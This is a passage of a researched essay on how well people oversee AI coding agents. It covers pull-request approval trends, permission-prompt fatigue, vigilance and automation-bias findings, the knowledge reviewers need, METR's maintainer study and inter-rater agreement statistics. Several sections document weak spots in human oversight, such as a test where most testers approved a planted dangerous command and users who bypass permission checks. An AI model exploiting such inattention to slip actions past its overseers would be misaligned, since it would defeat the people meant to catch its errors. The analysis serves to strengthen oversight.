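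Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best. They argue that reviewers who had simply gained justified trust in the agents would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. The weakness of this argument is that better code would also give reviewers fewer problems to comment on. All four main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

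There is some evidence that better code does not fully explain the rise in approval of agent-written changes. Approval rose with a reviewer's own experience but hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. This argument is reasonable, but experience and date rise together for each reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

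Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in another set of GitHub histories. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, they report that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written level of about 14% by early 2026. Both trends could be real, because more changes may get a human reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if she counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author.

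### Permission prompts

Coding agents also ask for approval while they work, for instance before they run a command or change a file. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, far more than the pull requests she has to review. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* of "approval fatigue", where people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

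Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that people engage with some requests. The two rates are not directly comparable, though, because a user may reject a good plan when she prefers another, while most individual commands are harmless and deserve approval.

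Plans are also easier to examine. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. Reading that line closely does not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, which the user can't see without opening the script.

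Many people turn permission prompts off rather than read them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

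People who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and highly experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5%. Some of them had apparently stopped approving each step and instead intervened when something looked wrong. That can work for a bad design, which a user can still change, but it does not protect against a command that deletes a database in one step.

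Anthropic had a research vendor test how well people examine permission prompts. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

If the testers approved harmless prompts as often as ordinary users approve prompts in general, then by Bayes' rule their approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a tester's approval lowers the chance of danger only from 1% to about 0.9%.

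Nothing the testers approved could damage a real project, so they may have approved commands more freely than a developer working on her own code would. Knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, though they did not know what the study measured. Anthropic had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was arguing for a product that replaces most prompts with an automated check. Even so, people at work could do several times better than 13.6% and still approve most dangerous commands.

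Repeated approvals are poor feedback for the same reason. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when time was short. If a system treated each click as a sign of what its user wanted, some of what it learned would reflect the user's fatigue instead.

### Why people miss faults

Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from practitioners' accounts, using a language model to label passages in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. In this theory, a heavier load makes reviewers skim and gradually makes them less willing to review well. The theory also holds that clean, professional-looking code makes them less vigilant, and that code whose purpose nobody can explain takes longer to check and gives them no standard to check it against. The researchers offer these as hypotheses because the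 documents record what people believe, and many come from vendors or enthusiastic early adopters.

Human-factors researchers study how people perform when they work with machines. Three findings from their experiments could apply here.

**Vigilance declines over time.** Norman Mackworth studied this problem for radar operators, who had to watch a screen for hours and report rare signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and occasionally took a double step. They caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and only around three-quarters after that, even though they knew exactly what to look for and the signals got no harder to see.

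Anthropic's experiment comes closest to testing this on people who supervise AI. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison seems to be between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through faster from the start. Anthropic could have ruled this out by fixing each tester's session length in advance and choosing at random when the dangerous command appeared.

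Answering permission prompts is fairly similar to watching Mackworth's dial, because small, similar events keep arriving and hardly any matter. Reviewing a pull request is less similar, since the reviewer can set her own pace and take a break. A structural engineer who checks two long AI-drafted reports a week is doing something even less like Mackworth's task.

**People miss more errors when errors are rare.** Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

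If the same holds for AI output, each improvement in a model makes the remaining faults harder for people to catch. In 1,000 images, people miss 35 of 500 tools when half the images contain one, and 3 of 10 when only 1% do. Fewer faults get through overall, but reviewers are less likely to catch any particular one, such as a retry that charges customers twice.

None of the studies of AI output described here tested whether people miss more problems when problems are rare. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Many misses would be expected in that condition, based on the luggage experiment, but no group saw dangerous commands often. An experiment on engineers would have to give similar reviewers sets of pull requests with different shares of planted faults.

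**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. The aided students could see the same gauges but had come to rely on the aid's announcements.

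In code review, engineers might rely too much on passing tests or on an AI reviewer that reports no problems. Newman and colleagues, citing two earlier studies of code review, warn that tools which direct reviewers' attention may make them worse at finding defects independently. In their own survey, 46% of the people who answered questions about AI review worried at least half the time that their reviews were insufficient after they had relied on AI. This result shows concern about automation bias but does not measure the bias itself. A direct test would give engineers the same faulty change, some with a clean AI review attached and some without, and compare how many in each group found the fault.

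## What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer with all the time she wants can still approve the payment change, because the retry is tidy, follows common practice and passes its tests. She needs to know how the payment service behaves to see what is wrong with the retry, and she cannot learn that from the pull request.

Reviewers draw on three kinds of knowledge. *General engineering skill* is what any competent engineer in the field has, such as the ability to follow a program's logic. *Domain expertise* is the knowledge of a technical field, such as payments, needed to tell a right output from a wrong one. *Local knowledge* covers one organisation's systems, history and conventions, and much of it is unwritten. The agent's payment code could contain any of the faults below, and each takes a different kind of knowledge to catch.

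| Knowledge needed | Fault in the payment code | Why the fault is easy to miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| General engineering skill | The code ignores every error from the payment service and marks the order as paid | The reviewer has to trace what happens when a call fails |
| Domain expertise | The code multiplies every price by 100 to get the currency's smallest unit | This is right for dollars and euros, but payment systems treat the yen as having no smaller unit, so a 500-yen order becomes 50,000 |
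| Local knowledge | The code sends the request again after five seconds of silence | Retrying is normal, and only people who have worked with this service know that it may already have taken the money |

The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are blurred. A payments specialist from another firm would know that a payment service that doesn't respond may still have taken the money, so she might well ask about the retry. But she could not answer the question herself, and she would not know that a nightly job sorts out such orders. The firm can hire a payments specialist, but she will still have to gain the local knowledge on the job.

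Reviewers who lack this knowledge also give worse feedback. If the agent had used the queue from the start, a reviewer who did not know the service might have asked for a retry instead, and a colleague might have copied her mistaken correction into the rules file.

### Sound advice on the wrong machine

Andrikopoulos (2026), a systems engineer for thirty years, describes an error of this kind in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*. It arose in a personal Linux project where some processor cores had to respond with very little delay. These cores were isolated, meaning that the operating system keeps ordinary work off them so that nothing interrupts a time-critical program.

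A language model recommended that he read and write files near these cores with io_uring because it is asynchronous and fast. io_uring is a Linux interface that lets a program queue its requests and carry on without waiting for the results. It works well when the files support requests that never make the caller wait. Otherwise, Linux hands the requests to worker threads, which need a processor core to run on. The scheduler, which assigns threads to cores, was free to put these threads on the isolated cores, where they could interrupt the time-critical program that io_uring was supposed to protect.

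General skill would not have exposed the problem, because asynchronous input and output usually reduces waiting. Andrikopoulos needed domain expertise to know about the fallback to worker threads, and local knowledge of his own machine's files and cores. He now asks which configurations would make a proposed mechanism cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A stronger model with a full description of the machine might also have caught the error, since the Linux fallback is public knowledge.

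One engineer's account can show that such an error happens and how, but not how common it is. Andrikopoulos picked the case to illustrate his argument, gives no measurements of the delay, and was the only judge of what went wrong. He says his cases cannot establish the size of any effect. To establish that, someone would have to collect all the advice a model gave on many such projects, good and bad, and have other specialists test it on the machines in question.

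One of the developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described a similar error in a mail product. The AI's change fixed the reported problem but broke the way everyone views mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed only after the change had gone into the shared code. This is one person's recollection with few technical details, but a reviewer could easily have checked the reported problem, found it solved and approved the change. To object, she would have needed to know what else depended on that code and how people mostly use the product.

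Other interviewees said that AI misses context more often in old or very large codebases. Old code mixes new and outdated ways of doing things, and the AI may copy the outdated ones. A developer whose repository holds more than 22,000 projects doubted that AI would find how one of them had already solved a problem. Reviewers have the same difficulty. In the survey, 27% said that, at least half the time, they came across code that reimplemented something already in the codebase. They could notice this only if they already knew about the earlier version or looked for it.

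### Where checking is easier than producing

Human feedback would take much less work if checking an answer were always easier than producing one. Sometimes it is much easier. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 3,599 takes a lot of trial and error by hand, but checking 59 × 61 takes one multiplication. Mathematicians can get a similar advantage from a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A reader then does not need to follow the proof, but she still has to make sure that the formal statement is the one she wanted to prove.

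The closest equivalent in ordinary software is a failing test. If the agent's code fails the payment task in the firm's test set, a reviewer can reject it without reading it.

That is only true if the test itself is right. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 60 AI-written changes to Django, a Python web framework, that passed a benchmark's usual tests but failed a stricter set. Eight of the 60 turned out to be correct. Seven of these had failed over a detail that the task never specified, such as the wording of a message, and one because the test was broken. Of 30 changes that passed both sets, three were wrong because they mishandled an input that no test contained. The researchers chose these changes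 for their study, so the proportions do not apply to AI-written code in general.

Even good tests are much better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. A single failure proves that the code does not always work, whereas a pass covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a payment service charges the customer but returns no response once in every 1,000 calls, on average. A run of 100 test payments would miss the fault about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take roughly 3,000 payments. If the tests use a simulated service that always responds, they will never reveal the fault, however many are run.

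**Behaviour under load** is hard to check by reading code. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. Engineering leaders rated AI-written code above their own people's at review, praising its structure and consistent style. In operation, according to New Relic, AI code caused nearly twice as many critical problems as peer-reviewed human code. New Relic has an obvious interest in this result, and the comparison may be unfair. Most teams in the survey said they often ship AI code without checking it line by line, so the difference could come from the missing review rather than from who wrote the code. Still, a reviewer would struggle to see the weak spots listed in the survey, such as several processes acting at once, just by reading.

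**Security** is difficult because a control can appear to work while protecting nothing. Andrikopoulos found an example when he reviewed a list of network addresses allowed to reach his home system. One entry should have ended in "/24", which admits the 256 addresses that share the same first 24 bits. It ended in "/" alone, which the software read as "/0", a setting that requires no bits to match and so admits every address. A test that an allowed machine could connect would have passed, so to find the error someone had to think of trying a machine that should have been refused.

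Reviewers do not always leave a visible discussion of such risks. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), 73.5% of AI-written pull requests that restructured code were merged. Some of them introduced findings from Bandit, a tool that scans Python for security problems, and had no visible discussion of security. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since scanners raise false alarms and a reviewer may have dismissed one without recording it.

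Checking **design** is the part of review most like writing the code. To judge whether a change is built the right way, a reviewer has to think of other ways to build it and work out how each would affect the rest of the system. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a widely used Python library. A contributor added a feature that did what he wanted, but he changed a public interface to do it. A reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's existing code and suggested adding a new parameter instead.

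An expert's objection can sometimes become a test, which makes checking easy again. *SWE-Gate* used language models to turn real review comments into 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task had one test for the repair and another for the reviewer's requirement. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the first test, but 221 of them (34%) failed the second, even though the models had been told the requirement. A program could catch all 221 failures, but only because a reviewer had known enough to raise the requirement.

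Reviewers seem to know how little they can conclude from a passing test. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed them on whether they would accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed all automated checks. Few were willing to do so for security-sensitive code, complex features or code that does several things at once, even when a person had written the change. They were even less willing when an AI had written it.

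### What project maintainers would merge

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often knowledgeable reviewers object to code that has passed its tests. Its study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

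METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, covering 95 problems, and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. Some of their objections to AI code must therefore reflect personal taste or standards that have changed. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

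After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded the solutions than when the tests did. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a firm might be able to fix with better instructions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem.

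METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate.

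The study has several limits:

- The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so nobody can tell whether the projects differ or the people do.
- The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers.
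- Maintainers could not run the usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human solutions or guessed which ones came from an AI.
- The tasks were small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

The models are also old by now. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, includes no repeat with newer models as of mid-November 2026. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. Contamination makes high test scores less impressive, but it does not obviously explain the gap, since a model that remembered the official solution should have satisfied the maintainers too.

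So the size of the gap today is unknown. It may well have narrowed, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, one of the things maintainers had objected to. The study is better evidence for the more modest claim that people who know a project find faults its tests do not cover.

### Experts, non-experts and models

A reviewer who lacks domain expertise may not be able to make up for it by searching the web. In 2023, Rein and colleagues tested this with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that web searches would be of little help. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other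 fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the difference is larger than it looks. Suppose people know a share k of the answers and guess the rest at random. Their score is then

k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 65% implies that the experts knew about 53% of the answers, and 34% implies that the non-experts knew 12%. People can often rule out an option or two, so both estimates are probably a little too high.

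The best model at the time scored 39%, closer to the non-experts' score. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that models passed the experts within roughly a year. The best result in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking last updated in September 2026, is 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on these questions because scores have little room to improve. This figure is not comparable with the experts' 65%, because Diamond is a selection of 198 questions that the expert checkers had answered correctly. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that leading models now exceed PhD-level experts on Diamond.

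GPQA is therefore no longer useful for measuring what models cannot do. Its result for non-experts still matters, because a reviewer from another field may be no better at looking things up than they were. She can now ask a second model, which will often give the right answer. But when the two models disagree, she again has to judge a subject she doesn't know, and this is harder if training has made one of them good at convincing non-experts.

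The GPQA results also don't show that models have made expert reviewers unnecessary. Each GPQA question has exactly one right answer and contains everything an expert needs to find it. The reviewer of the payment change has to realise that there is a question at all, and the answer depends on a service that no textbook describes. As models gain domain expertise, local knowledge probably becomes a larger part of what people add. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 32% of those asked said that, at least half the time, AI reviewers' comments were wrong because the AI lacked unwritten project knowledge.

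### Why expert reviewers are scarce

A team can have enough review capacity overall but too few reviewers who know a particular service. Suppose the agent opens 320 pull requests a week, which puts the example team's utilisation at 0.8. Of these, 48 touch payments, and only two of the 20 engineers know the payment service. Those two can review 40 pull requests a week in total, so their utilisation is 48/40 = 1.2 and their backlog grows by eight a week. The other 18 engineers receive 272 pull requests a week and can review 360.

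The team can let the backlog grow, send payment changes to people who do not know the service, or teach a third engineer. With three engineers, utilisation for payment changes would fall to 0.8. However, teaching her takes time from the two who already have none to spare, and the benefit comes later.

Hiring experts helps less than it seems to. The firm has to pay each expert and gives up whatever she would otherwise have built. It must then find out whether her judgements are good, which often takes another expert. METR paid its maintainers by the hour and added a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so it needed the peers' time as well. Firms also cannot buy local knowledge from outside.

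The same few people often have to deal with the faults that get past review. In the New Relic survey, engineers who keep systems running reported spending up to a third of their working week sorting out and rewriting AI code that had gone live unchecked. Help Net Security describes these engineers as the most experienced staff, and they are presumably also the people who could have caught many of these faults in review.

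The supply of experts may also shrink, because engineers learn partly through code review. Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 62% agreed that their exchanges with code authors now feel less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. One interviewee who used to teach junior engineers through his comments now sees himself as "just a pass through back to these LLMs", because the code authors pass his comments to their agents.

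The same survey gives less cause for concern about local knowledge. While 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase, 38% disagreed, and the difference was not statistically significant. AI may even help, since 79% of respondents who answered a question about how they use it for review said it helped them understand pull requests. Interviewees relied on it most in parts of the code they did not know.

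But a reviewer who understands a change with an AI's help may still miss what the AI got wrong. These are also impressions, mostly from people who learned to review before AI. Only 8% of the survey's respondents had never reviewed without it, and it is largely unknown whether such reviewers build up the same knowledge. A firm could find out by having some newcomers review without AI for their first months, then giving all the newcomers changes with planted faults that can only be spotted by someone who knows the firm's systems.

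### Competence as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee *high-risk* AI systems to be competent. These systems include AI used as a safety component in electricity supply or road traffic, and AI that screens job applicants. An agent that writes code for a web shop would normally fall outside this category.

Article 14 concerns how providers design such a system. The people who oversee it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The article names automation bias as a tendency that overseers should remain aware of.

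Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as electricity supply and hiring. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). For AI built into certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

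Neither article prescribes a qualification or a number of hours of training, so each organisation has to work out what competence means for its own system. At a company that runs an electricity grid, an engineer who knows power systems in general but has never worked with that grid probably lacks some of the competence she needs.

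## Whether reviewers agree with one another and with themselves

Two engineers who both know the payment service can give different verdicts on the same change. One of them may have overlooked something, or they may want different things from the code. A firm needs to find out which, because a verdict that goes into a rules file, a test set or a model's weights affects far more than one change.

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often different reviewers give the same verdict on the same output. *Self-agreement* is how often one reviewer repeats a verdict when judging the same output again. *Accuracy* is how often a verdict matches the right answer, where there is one. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls the three reproducibility, stability and accuracy.

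A high score on one of these measures does not guarantee a high score on another. Two engineers who have never worked with the payment service may both approve the retry in March and again in June. They agree with each other and with themselves, but they are wrong both times because the retry charges customers twice.

Consistent reviewers can also disagree with one another. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how similar two AI responses were. When some pairs came back after a long delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between people on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. (One point is a quarter of the scale, so the test of self-agreement was fairly lenient.)

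Reviewers' accuracy only loosely limits how often they disagree. If two reviewers each get 80% of the same accept-or-reject decisions right, they could agree on anywhere from 60% of the decisions, if their mistakes are all on different changes, to 100%, if their mistakes are all on the same ones.

### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement can look impressive when reviewers approve nearly everything. Suppose two engineers on the invented team review the same 100 pull requests:

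| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| A rejects | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 86 of the 100. But two people who each accepted 87% of changes at random would also agree most of the time. They would both accept 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of changes and both reject 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7%, which makes 77.4% in total. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers filled:

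κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38. It is this low because when one engineer rejects a change, the other rejects it in only 6 of 13 cases. This disagreement matters because the firm has reviewers to catch faulty changes.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If the same two engineers had both accepted 43 changes, both rejected 43 and disagreed on 14, their raw agreement would still be 0.86, but kappa would be 0.72. If they had both accepted 98 changes and each rejected a different one of the remaining two, their raw agreement would be 0.98, but kappa would be just below zero.

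Some researchers therefore use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, when one category dominates. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026) used it for some of its labels. For two possible verdicts, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of changes accepted. In the example, this estimate is 0.226 and AC1 is 0.82. The same 100 pairs of verdicts look poor on one accepted measure and very good on another, so a firm should keep the full table as well as the statistic.

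*Krippendorff's alpha* compares disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha for the two engineers is also about 0.38. Cohen's kappa handles two reviewers who have judged all the same items. Alpha is needed when more than two reviewers have each seen a different selection of outputs, which is usual in a team of 20. It can also take the size of a disagreement into account, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as closer than ratings of 1 and 5. However, alpha is undefined if every reviewer gives every output the same verdict, such as when a team approves everything, even though raw agreement is then perfect.

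Measuring agreement also takes review time. Getting a second verdict on each of 100 pull requests takes the invented team 40 hours, a quarter of its weekly capacity. The resulting kappa of 0.38 is still imprecise, since the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. Structural engineers who spend days checking each report may never collect enough double reviews to estimate agreement even that precisely.

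### How often experts agree

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had professionals compare work by AI models and human experts on the same task. The tasks came from 44 occupations, including software development and industrial engineering. The work was unlabelled, though graders could sometimes guess its source from the style. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

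Graders compared the model's work with the human's and either preferred one or called a tie. Two graders who gave the same verdict counted as agreeing fully, a tie and a preference counted as half an agreement, and opposite preferences counted as none. On this measure, agreement among the experts was 70.8%, and agreement between an automated grader and the experts was 65.7%.

The experts' 70.8% agreement rate includes agreement by chance. Two graders who picked at random and never declared a tie would agree on half the comparisons, so the experts' figure would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. This conversion is rough because it ignores ties. Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa or alpha because they considered them less directly applicable to graded verdicts, although alpha has a version for ordered scales.

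Experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. If that pattern has continued, expert verdicts will have become less consistent since 2025 as models improved.

In a newer and much smaller test of code review itself, *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked three expert developers to label 60 reviews by an AI agent, distinguishing comments that found a known bug from comments that were useful in some other way. Raw agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, so one pair disagreed more often than not. With only 60 items, each figure could be off by more than ten percentage points through chance alone.

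Agreement seems to depend on what people are judging. For *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts rated answers to questions about code repositories, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.84 for correctness but 0.32 for clarity. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), people rated summaries of code. Their agreement on whether the content was adequate was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python, but on whether the summary was concise it was 0.58 and 0.57.

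Alpha may be low for clarity because experts, plausibly, agree less about style than about facts. But it may also be low because nearly all the answers were clear. The ratings would then hardly vary, and alpha can be low in that case even when the raters mostly agree, as kappa was in the example with 98 shared approvals.

Maintainers in METR's study rejected some human solutions that their projects had once merged. They may have objected mostly to finishing touches, since on average they judged the human solutions to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR assigned each solution to a single reviewer, so the study cannot show how often two maintainers would agree today.

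### Judging the same output twice

Researchers rarely check whether people agree with themselves when asked the same question again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported such a check. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the same work had measured this, and the field has no standard for how long to wait before asking again.

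Self-agreement helps separate slips from lasting differences between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers have identical standards, but each slips at random on 10% of her verdicts. Each will repeat her own earlier verdict 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and will agree with the other reviewer equally often. If a firm's reviewers instead repeat themselves 95% of the time but agree with each other only 82% of the time, random slips cannot explain the gap. The reviewers must know different things, read the criteria differently or want different things.

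Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how well 63 researchers at Duke University agreed with themselves. Each rated one human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without knowing they would see it again. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had repeated their scores exactly, was 0.59. An individual researcher's score would have had to change by more than about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to be clear evidence that their opinion had changed.

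Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the same people. The new ideas seemed to score better, but the improvement disappeared after the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the idea they rated in both rounds. A system tuned to one round of feedback may partly have learned how its reviewers felt when they gave it.

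However, the correction is unreliable because it depends on a single repeated idea, whose average rating rose by 0.44 points, a change that was not statistically significant. Subtracting such a noisy number could hide a real improvement. Nearly half of the AI ideas also appeared in both rounds, which limited how much better the second set could be. Early research ideas are probably also harder to judge consistently than a pull request with a clear purpose.

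People may also change their criteria while reviewing. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. In their study, nine practitioners who used language models at work built automatic checks for a simple task in which a model extracted names from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool used their marks to choose among candidate checks.

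Participants' criteria drifted as they saw more outputs. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected. Others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then decided after seeing more outputs that it was enough if most were.

One participant twice marked an output as bad, although he didn't think it was, to be consistent with his earlier marks. This would have raised his self-agreement but made his feedback less accurate, so a firm testing reviewers' consistency has good reason not to show them their old verdicts.

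Shankar and colleagues had only nine participants, used a 2024 model, and did not measure how many marks would have changed. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) supports part of their account. Its evaluators' judgements of AI answers drifted and differed over three rounds, even after the researchers simplified the task. Even when their scores were unanimous, the evaluators sometimes explained them differently. Two engineers might both reject the payment change, one because of the retry and the other because of a variable name, and their corrections would teach an agent different things.

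Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the weight people gave to originality, feasibility and other criteria stayed about the same between rounds, even though the scores changed. The two results are compatible because Shankar's participants were working out what they wanted from an unfamiliar task, while Zhang's had eight fixed criteria and years of experience in their fields. A firm should expect the most drift when it starts to review a new kind of output, and it should review its earliest labels again once the criteria have settled.

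### Four sources of disagreement

Reviewers can disagree for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Source | Example from the payment change | How a firm can recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A reviewer knows the service but overlooks the retry | She reverses her verdict on a second look | A second look or another independent reviewer |
| Unclear criteria | One reviewer takes "tested" to include a failed payment and the other does not | They use the same word for different requirements | Define the criterion with examples, then review old cases again |
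| Different knowledge | Only one reviewer knows that the service may take the money without responding | The other changes her mind when she hears this | Share the fact, or send such changes to people who know it |
| Legitimate preference | One reviewer likes detailed log messages and the other likes short ones | They understand each other and still disagree | Let whoever owns the code choose, or record both preferences |

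In the tweet experiment, all nine practitioners wanted no hashtags in the output, but this criterion was unclear. One meant that the model should ignore a name such as Nike if it appeared in a hashtag. Another wanted the model to extract the name and leave out the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and suited only the second person. More votes on the outputs would not have helped, because the two were applying different criteria.

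Majority voting works best against slips, but it works badly when only a few reviewers have the necessary knowledge. If the invented team picks three of its 20 engineers at random to vote on the retry, the panel has a 28% chance of including at least one of the two who know the payment service, but only a 1.6% chance of including both. In most panels with someone who knows the answer, the other two therefore outvote her. The team would do much better to let one reasoned objection stop the change until somebody has checked the objection, though this would cause more false alarms.

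Scores for individual reviewers can cause the same problem. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents a tool that gives each reviewer a reliability score based on her agreement with herself and with others. A firm can use this score to weight her labels. This is sensible if everyone has the same information and some people are careless. On payment changes, though, the two experts would disagree with most of their colleagues and could get low scores. The firm could reduce this risk by comparing reviewers only on outputs whose right answer it has established in some other way.

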